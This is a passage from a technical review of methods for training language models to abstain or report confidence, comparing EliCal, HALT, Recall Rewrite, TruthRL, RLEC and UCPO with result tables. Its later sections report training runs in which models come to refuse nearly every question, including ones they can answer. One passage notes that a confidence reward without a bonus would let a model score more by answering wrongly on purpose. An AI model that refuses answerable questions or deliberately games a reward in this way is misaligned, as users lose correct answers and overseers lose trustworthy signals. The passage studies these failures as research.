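| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reward by answer | 76.6 | 81.1 | 66.8 | 64.6 |

Fine-tuning on binary labels worked best on the dataset used for training. On the new datasets, the reward by answer beat it by 16 to 28 points, but the reward by question already achieved more than half of that gain in five of the six comparisons. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to explain more of the improvement than the finer labels do. The reward for correct answers may explain some of the rest, since the Llama model's accuracy on ParaRel rose from 49% to 59%.

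### Training on sampled accuracy itself

If the aim is to keep the whole grade, the developer can train the model to predict its sampled accuracy as a number. The difficulty is that measuring sampled accuracy requires a reference answer to every training question. Ni and colleagues reduce the number of references with a method called EliCal, which learns from agreement first and from accuracy afterwards:

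1. The developer freezes the model's original weights and adds LoRA weights, along with a small output layer that reads the activations at the last token of the question and returns a confidence score.
2. The new weights learn to predict agreement, the share of 20 sampled answers that match the greedy one, on about 568,000 questions. This stage needs no reference answers.
3. They then learn to predict sampled accuracy on 1,000 questions that do have references.

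Both stages minimise the squared difference between the predicted score and the target. Because the score comes before the answer, a system can use it to decide whether to answer, abstain or search for documents. Freezing the original weights is meant to protect the model's ability to answer.

The main measure is AUROC, the percent probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gets 50, and a perfect score is 100. The table gives the average over five datasets that supplied training questions and five that didn't.

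| Source of the confidence score | Questions with references | Qwen2.5-7B, familiar | Qwen2.5-7B, new | Llama3-8B, familiar | Llama3-8B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 20 samples, no training | 0 | 73.6 | 70.2 | 77.4 | 77.5 |
| Training on agreement | 0 | 71.2 | 69.7 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Training on accuracy | 1,000 | 73.4 | 77.3 | 74.9 | 74.8 |
| Training on agreement, then accuracy | 1,000 | 84.4 | 84.5 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
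| Training on accuracy | 568,000 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.3 | 81.4 |

With Qwen2.5-7B, using 1,000 references after the agreement stage worked almost as well as using references for every question. The result for Llama3-8B was weaker, only about 2 points above untrained agreement, but the trained score avoids the 20 extra answers that agreement requires for each user question.

The gain also varies widely between datasets. For Qwen2.5-7B, about four fifths of the average gain over untrained agreement on familiar datasets comes from 2WikiMultihopQA, which supplied a third of the test questions. Agreement scored 55 there, which is nearly useless, while EliCal scored 82. On TriviaQA, EliCal was slightly worse than agreement, at 87.5 against 90.2. Reference answers are most useful where a model tends to give the same wrong answer across samples.

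EliCal beat training on accuracy alone on MMLU, even when both methods used all 568,000 references. MMLU's multiple-choice format was absent from training, so learning to report agreement may transfer better to new formats than learning which kinds of question the model gets right.

EliCal needs fewer reference answers, but it does not reduce computing time. It generates one greedy answer and 20 samples for each of 568,000 questions, nearly 12 million answers in total, and another model has to compare them. Ni and colleagues' results show that a model can learn graded labels, but not how much a binary split would lose, because they did not train a model on binary labels for comparison.

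*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) uses the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer, which requires neither repeated samples nor reference answers. This signal's AUROC was between 73 and 86. But the method applies a threshold to turn the signal into binary labels before training, so the model isn't trained on the graded values.

### What the user learns

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.9 on 100 questions and 0.3 on another 100. If it is trained on binary labels with a threshold of 0.1, it answers all 200 without stating its confidence, and gets 120 right and 80 wrong. A user who counts a correct answer as 1 point and an error as −3 would score −120. If the model gave an accurate confidence with each answer, this user could ignore the answers marked 30% and score 60. Another user, who counts an error as only −0.25, could use the same model and would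 do best to use every answer.

For this to work, stated confidence has to match how often the answers are right, a property called calibration. Researchers usually measure it by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For Qwen2.5-7B, Ni and colleagues found an average gap of about 5 percentage points on familiar datasets and 6 on new ones after both stages, compared with 16 and 27 for untrained agreement.

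A small gap is not enough, though. A model that is right 60% of the time could state 60% confidence in every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't show users which answers to trust. Thermometer, an earlier method that Ni and colleagues tested, came close to this. Its gap on familiar datasets was 6 points, but its AUROC was only 59 because it mostly lowered confidence on all questions alike.

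Training on graded labels also doesn't guarantee that a model will state graded confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on 2,000 TriviaQA questions. Each target contained the model's most frequent answer and a confidence between 5% and 95%, set by how many of ten samples were correct. On 1,000 test questions, the trained model stated 5% confidence 494 times and 95% confidence 498 times, so its stated confidence was almost binary despite the graded labels.

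The reason is probably the training data. At a temperature of 0.7, the model got all ten samples right or all ten wrong on 85% of the questions, and only 308 questions fell in between. For a model like this, graded labels add little information to a binary split.

The two confidence levels were informative, since 77% of the answers marked 95% were right, compared with 22% of those marked 5%. AUROC rose from 55 to 77, and it stayed at chance when Cacioli shuffled the confidence targets among the questions, so the model had learned more than a format. But both levels were too extreme, with the higher one about 17 points too high and the lower one about 17 points too low.

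### Choosing the threshold later

A developer who wants to move the threshold after training only needs scores that rank questions correctly. Unlike a user, the developer can work with scores that are all too high, because they can set the threshold using questions with known answers. Ni and colleagues did this with a fifth of each test set, choosing the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The Gemma model that outputs only 5% or 95% would offer just one useful threshold, however accurate its ranking.

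MULTISAMPLE may also let a developer choose the threshold after training. If the trained model's probability of abstaining is about one minus its accuracy, the developer could have the model answer unless that probability is above 0.9, which corresponds to an accuracy threshold of 0.1. Evaluating the model this way would show how much of MULTISAMPLE's gain came from its stricter implied threshold.

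Cheng and colleagues also left the choice of threshold open, by putting the strictness in the prompt. They combined the labels from all ten thresholds and stated the model's "confidence level" before each question, from 1.0 for the most lenient threshold down to 0.1 for the strictest. A further set at level 0 had only abstentions. The DuBridge question, with a sampled accuracy of 0.7, would have an answer as its target at the seven levels from 0.4 to 1.0 and an abstention at the four lower levels. MULTISAMPLE mixes its targets similarly, but here the level in the prompt determines which one the model should give.

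At the strictest threshold, this model answered 27.4% of the questions correctly and correctly abstained on 48.6%, compared with 28.6% and 46.2% for the model trained on that threshold alone. It had a higher truthful rate than the separately trained model at every threshold compared. Both models at a given threshold are scored against the same test labels, so the comparison avoids the main flaw of the truthful rate. One model could therefore replace ten without an obvious loss, although the single model was trained with a different learning rate and fewer passes through the data.

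### What the grade costs

A grade from a few samples is noisy. With ten samples, a question with a true accuracy of 0.7 has a 27% chance of getting the label 0.7 and a 30% chance of getting one that is off by at least 0.2. A binary split at 0.5 would label the same question correctly 95% of the time.

Much of this noise averages out over many similar training questions. When Ni and colleagues used 2 samples instead of 20 in the agreement stage, the AUROC after both stages stayed at 84.4 on familiar datasets. They didn't reduce the number of samples used for the 1,000 accuracy labels, which cover far fewer questions to average over.

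*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) does the averaging before training. It groups questions by how many of the model's sampled answers agree, and uses each group's accuracy, plus a little random noise, as the confidence target. On a hard multiple-choice test, the target might be only 0.35 for questions where eight of ten answers agree. Averaging removes most of the sampling noise, but it gives the same target to questions the model consistently gets right and questions on which it consistently repeats a mistake.

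Low grades create a different problem, because the developer has to choose which answer to pair with them. Cacioli first kept only questions whose most frequent answer was correct, to avoid training the model on errors. Almost all the remaining confidence targets were 95%, and the model learned to state high confidence on nearly everything. The later run that produced the two-level split included the other 893 questions and trained the model on their wrong answers.

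*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) avoids this choice by applying the loss for stated confidence to all responses and the loss for reasoning and answers only to correct ones.

However, the Gemma model's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 57% to 50% whether or not the wrong answers were included in training, so they may not have caused the drop. Such a drop also makes the grades out of date, because they describe how often the model was right before training. Freezing the original weights and predicting confidence separately, as EliCal does, is a safer way to avoid this than filtering the training questions.

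## Labelling the separate claims in a long answer

One label per question works when the answer is a single fact, but a biography may contain ten facts, and the model may get only some of them right. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each of ten claims right, independently, only 11% of its biographies will contain no errors. Labelling the biographies with errors unknown trains the model to withhold many claims it would have got right, while labelling them known keeps the claims it would have got wrong.

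In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025), Llama-3-70B wrote biographies with about ten claims each before fine-tuning, and 31% of those claims were correct. HALT trains the model on its own answers after removing the wrong claims. For maths problems, where each step depends on the last, it instead cuts everything from the first error onwards and adds "Unsure from here".

The study compares HALT with the whole-question labels of Cheng and colleagues, using the harmonic mean of correctness (the share of the answer's claims that are right) and completeness (the share of the target claims that the answer includes). When the target claims were those Llama-3-70B had got right before training, HALT scored 0.68 on biographies and whole-question labels scored 0.44. When they were all the claims needed for a full answer, HALT's lead narrowed, with scores of 0.33 and 0.28, and for Gemma-2-9B whole-question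 labels did slightly better.

### Recall Rewrite

HALT can only keep claims that the model happened to make. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, start from a response written by a person and test which of its claims the model can recall. They call this method Recall Rewrite:

1. A second model, GPT-5-mini, splits the response into claims. It sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions, and the developer always keeps these.
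2. For each remaining claim, GPT-5-mini writes five questions that should draw out the claim without giving it away.
3. The model that the developer wants to train answers each question twice at temperature 0.5.
4. GPT-5-mini judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
5. The developer keeps the claim if at least two questions yield a supporting answer and at most two yield a contradicting one.
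6. GPT-5-mini rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

Suppose a response contains the invented claim "The Arlen Bridge opened in 1932", and the model gives these answers:

| Question | First answer | Second answer | Supports | Contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1932 | 1932 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 1932 | 1935 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 1935 | 1932 | Yes | Yes |
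| 4 | In the 1930s | In the 1930s | No | No |
| 5 | 1932 | In the 1930s | Yes | No |

Four questions yield a supporting answer and two yield a contradicting one, so the claim stays. If one answer to question 4 had been "1935", three questions would have yielded a contradicting answer and the claim would have been removed, even though five of the ten answers would still have been right.

The two counts act as a threshold that depends on what the model does when it isn't right. If its other answers are all vague or off the point, only the first count matters, and a claim has an even chance of staying when about 17% of answers support it. If its other answers all contradict the claim, at least three of the five questions need two right answers, which raises the figure to about 71%. Both figures assume independent answers. In the earlier formula, they correspond to error penalties of about 0.2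 and 2.4. The higher penalty in the second case makes some sense, because a model that confidently gives a different date is more likely to mislead a user than one that gives no date.

The method also makes mistakes that a simple count of right answers would avoid. One response stated that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Seven answers supported this claim, but the method removed it because three questions each produced one answer naming the wrong city. The method kept a nearly identical claim in the same response with only four supporting answers, because none contradicted it. Of the 8,199 claims that Becker and colleagues removed for Qwen3-4B, 19% had no contradicting answer. For some of these, the model had probably learned the fact, but the questions failed to elicit it.

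### Fewer false claims, and fewer true ones

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 3,500 prompts from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They tested it on WildHalu, which asks about 500 varied subjects such as companies and medicines, and on requests for 500 biographies. A grading pipeline split each answer into claims and checked them against web pages or Wikipedia.

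Becker and colleagues also tested three other ways of keeping unfamiliar facts out of the training data, since training on them can increase errors. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) replaces human responses to factual prompts with the model's own, though Becker and colleagues used only its supervised stage. Evidence Rewrite, their own variant, also removes the model's claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. UNIT-cut, from *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025), keeps the human response but removes the quarter of its claims with the highest uncertainty, measured from the model's token probabilities.

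The counts of false claims below follow from the published counts and shares of supported claims.

| Method | WildHalu, supported / false | Share supported | Biographies, supported / false | Share supported | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 8,059 / 2,460 | 76.6% | 5,061 / 9,000 | 36.0% | 4 |
| FLAME | 7,882 / 2,920 | 73.0% | 5,066 / 9,830 | 34.0% | 6 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 7,842 / 1,950 | 80.1% | 3,663 / 5,000 | 42.3% | 6 |
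| UNIT-cut | 8,111 / 1,880 | 81.2% | 5,043 / 6,140 | 45.1% | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 6,157 / 1,160 | 84.2% | 2,561 / 2,000 | 56.2% | 252 |

Recall Rewrite has the highest share of supported claims on both tests, but it also gives the fewest supported claims. Compared with standard fine-tuning, it makes about 7,000 fewer false claims and 2,500 fewer true ones in the biographies. This is worthwhile if a false claim does at least 0.4 times as much harm as a true one does good. On WildHalu, it loses more true claims than false ones, so a false claim would have to do at least 1.5 times as much harm as a true one does good.

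UNIT-cut is harder to beat. It avoided many false claims and lost almost no true ones. On WildHalu, Recall Rewrite is better than UNIT-cut only if a false claim does more than 2.7 times as much harm as a true one does good. For biographies, the threshold is 0.6. UNIT-cut's success is a little surprising, since Wu and colleagues found that even the best cut-off on this kind of uncertainty separated true claims from false ones with only about 62% accuracy, where chance is 50%. They also found that removing uncertain claims from training made answers less helpful.

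Becker and colleagues repeated the main comparison on OLMo 3 7B. The supported share of claims rose from 77.9% to 82.7% on WildHalu and from 37.3% to 47.3% on biographies, but the number of supported claims again fell. When OLMo's developers applied preference training to their own fine-tuned model, its supported share on biographies rose from 31% to 46% and its number of supported claims also rose, from 4,638 to 5,230, though the model refused 200 biographies instead of 9. Reinforcement learning aimed at long answers might have a similar effect. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows a trained model giving a longer and more accurate answer, but one example is weak evidence.

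### What the refusals do to the score

FActScore, a common score for long answers, is the average share of a response's claims that are supported. Becker and colleagues count a refusal as fully supported, so a model that refuses everything scores 100. Recall Rewrite scores 76.4 on biographies, compared with 34.1 for standard fine-tuning. But Recall Rewrite's 252 refusals contribute 50.4 of its 76.4 points, and the biographies the model wrote average only 52.

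Even that comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the remaining 248 people are easier to write about. For those 248, about 49% of the standard model's claims were supported, compared with 56% for Recall Rewrite. So roughly 12 points of the 20-point rise in the supported share come from declining to write about the other people, and 8 come from writing better biographies. On WildHalu, where Recall Rewrite refused only 55 prompts, about 5 of the 7.6 points come from better answers.

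Most of the refusals about people were well chosen. Recall Rewrite refused to write about 252 people. The standard model wrote about 248 of them, and for 224 of those, fewer than 40% of its claims were true. For example, it described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer. The refusals on WildHalu were less well chosen. For eight topics that Recall Rewrite refused there, at least 70% of the standard model's claims were true. One was the drug Lovenox, which the standard model described with 21 supported claims and no false ones.

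Recall Rewrite avoided nearly three quarters of the false claims it eliminated in biographies by refusing the whole prompt, although labelling claims separately was meant to prevent all-or-nothing answers. The rewriting step may be part of the cause. It turned 302 training responses into refusals, including 114 in which at most a quarter of the claims that needed knowledge were unknown. Seven had lost no claims. Some of these prompts asked for jokes or drawings, and the trained model later refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly creative ones.

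### Stricter and looser filters

Becker and colleagues tried four other rules for keeping a claim. They fixed the number of refusals in training at 100, so the default row differs from the main model. The second column shows the share of supporting answers at which a claim has a 50% chance of being kept. The first figure is for when all the other answers are vague, and the second is for when they all contradict the claim. Both are calculated as before.

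| Rule | Even chance of staying | Claims kept | WildHalu, supported | Biographies, supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 17% / 71% | 79% | 6,006 (82.8%) | 2,989 (43.9%) |
| No limit on contradictions | 17% / 17% | 85% | 6,877 (80.5%) | 3,870 (43.2%) |
| One supporting question is enough | 7% / 71% | 83% | 6,603 (80.9%) | 3,854 (43.0%) |
| No contradictions allowed | 17% / 93% | 62% | 5,312 (84.3%) | 2,802 (49.3%) |
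| Three questions with two supporting answers each | 71% / 71% | 54% | 5,206 (82.3%) | 3,198 (49.8%) |

"Claims kept" is a percentage of the claims that needed knowledge. As expected, looser rules gave more supported claims, and stricter ones usually gave a higher supported share. The strictest rule on supporting answers was an exception, beating the default on both measures on biographies but doing worse on both on WildHalu. Each row is a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance. On WildHalu, UNIT-cut gave more supported claims than either of the looser rules, and a higher share of its claims were supported.

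The number of refusals in training mattered more for biographies than any of these rules. With the default rule, increasing the refusals from 100 to 302 raised the supported share from 43.9% to 56.2% and the number of refused biographies from 66 to 252.

But refusals in the training data are not enough on their own. In another experiment, Becker and colleagues kept the same 302 refusals and 1,777 answers but changed which claims the answers contained.

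| Known share of the claims that needed knowledge | WildHalu, supported | Biographies, supported | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,418 (84.7%) | 2,679 (51.8%) | 214 |
| 50% | 5,806 (78.7%) | 4,268 (39.5%) | 13 |
| 0% | 4,458 (79.0%) | 3,680 (39.1%) | 4 |

Trained on the same number of refusals, the model refused to write 214 biographies when its other training answers contained only claims it knew, and 13 when half the claims were unknown. This is probably because answers full of unknown claims teach the model to write even when it lacks the knowledge, so a lack of knowledge no longer distinguishes the prompts it should refuse. The answers with only unknown claims were also shorter, but that can't explain why the 50% and 0% rows are so similar.

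### Questions with no answer

Becker and colleagues also tested the models on three sets of questions. Half of the questions were unanswerable because they rested on a false premise or mentioned something invented. The refusal rates for answerable questions can be calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Questions | Standard, unanswerable / answerable refused | Recall Rewrite, unanswerable / answerable refused |
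|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% / 12% | 64% / 23% |
| Invented concepts | 44% / 12% | 66% / 27% |
| Natural Questions with invented nouns | 51% / 24% | 79% / 47% |

Recall Rewrite refused more questions of both kinds. The share of questions it handled correctly rose by 3 to 4 points on the two sets about invented things and fell by 2 points on false premises. Some of the extra refusals may be reasonable, since a question can have an answer that a small model hasn't learned.

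### Knowledge probing at AI companies

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar step that Meta used to train Llama 3. Meta took a passage from the pretraining data, used Llama 3 to write a factual question about it, and sampled several answers from the model. Meta then used Llama 3 to check whether each answer agreed with the passage and whether it was informative. If the answers were consistently informative and wrong, Meta trained the model to refuse the question.

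This step gives each question one label, like the earlier methods. The labelling is apparently lenient, because a question that the model sometimes got right would keep its answer. Questions from the pretraining data have an advantage over trivia, because the model has certainly seen the fact. Meta's description of the step omits the number of samples and any measure of how well it worked.

Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a method closer to using a threshold of 0.5. The developers ran the model several times on questions from sources such as TriviaQA, then trained it to give the correct answer where it was usually right and to refuse where it was usually wrong. They also trained it to refuse altered questions that had no answer. In preference training, they ranked a correct answer above a refusal if the model was sometimes right, and a refusal above a wrong answer if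 it was sometimes wrong. A partly known question therefore appeared in both kinds of pair. This ranks the three outcomes sensibly but doesn't set the accuracy below which the model should refuse.

The K2-Horizon method also treats each response as a whole. Probing separate claims takes far more sampling. Recall Rewrite needed ten sampled answers for each of almost 40,000 claims, or about 115 answers per training response, plus $44 of GPT-5-mini usage. Becker and colleagues say that large training sets will need a cheaper approximation.

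## Choosing the threshold in training or at answer time

A developer can't change a threshold in the training labels without fine-tuning the model again. The developer can instead state the threshold in the prompt and train the model to follow it, set it through the rewards in reinforcement learning, or leave it out of training and apply it to a confidence score after the model answers.

| Where the threshold is | What it takes to change it |
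|---|---|
| Training labels | New labels and another fine-tuning run |
| Reward for abstaining | Another run of reinforcement learning |
| Instruction in the prompt | A different number in the prompt |
| Cut-off on a confidence score | A different cut-off |

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Cheng and colleagues train their adjustable model, whose prompt states how strict to be, with a method they call hindsight instruction relabelling. The model trains on each of about 79,000 questions eleven times, once for each of the ten thresholds and once with an abstention as the target, for a total of roughly 870,000 examples.

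Across the ten thresholds, the number in the prompt changes the target only for partly known questions, so the model probably learns what the number means from only about 40% of the questions.

On TriviaQA, this model did about as well as the separately trained ones. On Natural Questions, it had a higher truthful rate at the strictest level than the model trained on that threshold alone (72.3% compared with 69.9%) because it abstained more. It also declined to answer 99% of 8,857 questions about invented things, though both tests favour abstention.

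### The threshold implied by a reward

In reinforcement learning, rewards take the place of labels. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r. A model that is right with probability p earns on average p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, by answering. Answering is worthwhile when this is at least r, which gives

p ≥ (1 + r) / 2

Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining imply thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Penalties of 1/3, 1 and 3 for a wrong answer would give the same thresholds if abstaining earned 0. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses this second approach, fixing the reward for abstaining at 0 and varying the penalty for a wrong answer. It suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which imply thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99.

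*TruthRL* uses rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model reply to each question several times. GRPO calculates each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the reply's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes replies with a positive advantage more likely. The rewards are always based on the current model's replies, so they can't go out of date as labels do.

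TruthRL did better than a binary split in its own paper's tests. On average across four datasets, without retrieved documents, the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 32% of questions right and 53% wrong. Fine-tuning it on "I don't know" labels for questions with no correct answer in 256 samples gave 20% right and 34% wrong, while TruthRL gave 31% right and 21% wrong. However, the binary split used a very lenient threshold, counting a question as known if even one of the 256 samples was correct, so a stricter threshold might have avoided more errors.

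The reward also worked as a threshold in one test with retrieved documents on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark. The table shows percentages of all questions.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 reduced correct answers by 6.1 points and errors by 3.6 points, so it is worthwhile if an error does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. This ratio falls between 1 and 3, the ratios implied by the two rewards, as it should.

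### Coverage that hardly moves

Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not find the same control when they trained three models with TruthRL on three datasets without documents. One of the datasets, PopQA, has many questions about little-known people and things. The table shows coverage for each reward and the risk at a reward of 0.5.

| Model and test | Coverage, reward −0.5 | Reward 0 | Reward 0.5 | Risk, reward 0.5 |
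|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 51.7 | 50.6 | 47.0 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 19.5 | 19.7 | 23.2 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 73.9 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 50.1 | 50.5 | 46.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 20.3 | 20.1 | 19.0 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 79.1 | 78.1 | 76.7 | 15.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 74.2 | 77.5 | 75.5 | 34.7 |
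| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 38.2 | 43.4 | 45.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 91.7 | 90.1 | 92.4 | 11.1 |

Coverage varied by less than five points in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, it varied by seven points, but in the wrong direction, with the model answering more questions when abstaining earned more.

A model that followed a threshold of 0.75 would get at most about a quarter of its answers wrong, but all three models got 29% to 39% wrong on Natural Questions and PopQA. These error rates are too high for the narrow range to be harmless, as it could be if few questions had an accuracy between 0.25 and 0.75 and all three thresholds therefore gave nearly the same split. An inability to tell questions apart wouldn't explain the errors either, because the reward favours abstaining on any group of similar questions whose average accuracy is below 0.75.

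They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with five rewards for abstaining, from −1 to 0. At −1, abstaining earns the same as a wrong answer, and the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9, which implies a threshold of only 0.05, coverage dropped sharply, and raising the reward further changed it little.

### How training loses the size of the reward

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can remove the threshold from the training signal. Suppose a model replies to a question five times, with two wrong answers and three abstentions. If a wrong answer earns −1 and abstaining earns 0, the advantages are −1.22 for each wrong answer and 0.82 for each abstention. If abstaining earns 0.5 instead, the gap between the rewards grows from 1 to 1.5, but the standard deviation grows in proportion, so the advantages stay the same.

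This happens in every group with only two kinds of outcome. Groups with all three outcomes keep some of the signal, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* found that they were rare and became rarer during training. The division could also explain the sudden drop at −0.9, because it makes a gap of 0.1 count as much as a gap of 1.

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculate which threshold replaces the intended one when a model rarely answers. If one reply in five is an answer and the rest are abstentions, the answer's advantage is 2 if it is right and −2 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. The model therefore learns to answer when it is right more than half the time. A developer who wanted a threshold of 0.9 would get one of about 0.5 on such questions.

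The same problem affects reinforcement learning with a threshold in the prompt. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with a random threshold t in each prompt and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for errors. The refusal rate barely changed with the threshold, and the model refused too often even at a threshold of 0. They attributed this to noise from training on many thresholds at once.

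The newer method, RLEC, drops the division by the standard deviation. Without that division, large penalties would dominate training, such as the −9 for an error at a threshold of 0.9. RLEC therefore gradually scales down all the rewards at high thresholds. By the end of training, the reward at a threshold of 0.9 is 0.1 for a correct answer and −0.9 for an error, which leaves the break-even accuracy unchanged.

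With RLEC, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model abstained on about 19% of questions at a stated threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9, averaged over eight benchmarks. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. The model responded to the threshold, so the earlier failures weren't inevitable. But 81% is still below the 90% target, so raising the threshold makes the model more cautious without guaranteeing the stated accuracy.

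### How a model can end up refusing everything

Che and colleagues also describe a more severe failure that can occur without the division. Let a be the probability that the model answers a question, written as a = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), so that training moves v. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model, the KL penalty, which should pull v back towards its starting value v₀. If an error costs L, the combined push on v is

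a(1 − a) · [ p − (1 − p)L − β(v − v₀) ]

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both the reward's push and the pull back. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Once a model has almost stopped answering, it hardly ever earns a reward for a correct answer, and the penalty meant to keep it near its original behaviour has faded too.

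Questions with a low accuracy ought to end up there. The trouble is that all the questions share the same weights, so pushing v down on hard questions also pushes it down on easy ones. The collapse requires three conditions:

1. Answering every training question would lose points on average.
2. The questions share a limited internal signal of confidence.
3. The model can choose to abstain during training.

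The earlier model with 500 right and 500 wrong answers meets the first condition with a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, because it would score −1,000 by answering everything. Its average reward then rises towards zero as it stops answering, so the training curve looks like progress.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on a mix of easy and hard factual questions. On 500 questions it could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% right. In a control run that removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering just as quickly, then started again after about 6,000 steps.

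The control is strong evidence that training on hard questions can make a model refuse easy ones. But the researchers designed the training mix so that answering would lose points overall, and they made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token. TruthRL's models still answered between 19% and 92% of the questions. Che and colleagues note that TruthRL's default penalty for a wrong answer is 1, which the division leaves unchanged, and that its training data may not meet the first condition. The loss of reward size seems to better explain coverage that stays the same, and the collapse seems to better explain coverage that falls to zero.

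Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a similar collapse in *UCPO*. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for expressing uncertainty. When that amount was 0.5 or more, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct came to express uncertainty on every maths problem in training. It should have abstained on many, since it got only 19% right on average, but it had got 46% right on the easiest of five tests. Qwen3-8B, which got 75% right, hardly ever expressed uncertainty.

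Their method, UCPO, compares right answers only with wrong ones. It gives abstentions a separate advantage that grows when wrong answers are common in the group and shrinks when abstentions are common. This kept Llama from collapsing, and the accuracy of its answers on maths rose from 19% to 28%. However, the developer no longer has a reward that represents how bad an error is. In the tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the two Qwen models trained with UCPO answered 37% and 41% of PopQA questions and got 61% and 72% of those answers wrong, yet they answered under 18% of Natural Questions.

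Che and colleagues recommend leaving abstention out of training. The model always answers and gives a confidence c, and the developer applies the threshold only when the model is in use. The reward is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus 2 points for a right answer. Without those points, a model could earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.3 would earn 0.79 on average, while one that always answers wrongly and reports a confidence of 0 would earn 1. With the full reward, the small model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% instead of collapsing.

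### Filtering the answers afterwards

Selective answering requires only a confidence score for each answer, with no special training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested several scores, and two worked best.

Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. The software draws ten extra answers at temperature 1, grouping two together if each implies the other, and calculates the entropy of the groups' shares. If the model says "Physics" six times, "He worked in physics" once and "Music" three times, the groups have shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and the entropy is 0.61. Grouping the answers by wording, as R-Tuning-U does, would give 0.90.

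The other score comes from a probe like GeoDe's, except that it reads the model's activations at the end of the answer instead of the end of the question.

To compare these filters with abstention training, the researchers counted how many questions each trained model answered, then kept the same number of each filter's most confident answers. They also applied the filters to a model already trained by reinforcement learning for accuracy alone, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The table shows average risk over the nine combinations of model and dataset. Coverage differs between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

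| Abstention training | Its own risk | Original model, semantic entropy | Original model, probe | Trained for accuracy, semantic entropy | Trained for accuracy, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98 | 23.61 | 24.77 | 22.83 | 20.86 |
| TruthRL, reward −0.5 | 27.33 | 30.97 | 31.18 | 26.97 | 25.88 |
| TruthRL, reward 0 | 26.93 | 31.29 | 31.46 | 27.39 | 26.04 |
| TruthRL, reward 0.5 | 28.08 | 31.40 | 31.46 | 27.46 | 25.95 |
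| UCPO | 31.96 | 24.63 | 26.14 | 25.53 | 22.55 |

R-Tuning did worse than semantic entropy on the untrained model in all nine cases. The comparison used the "sure" and "unsure" version of R-Tuning, with one graded answer per question, so it didn't directly test splits based on ten samples or graded labels such as MULTISAMPLE. Semantic entropy is still a standard for judging them, since a filter that doesn't change the model is the obvious alternative.

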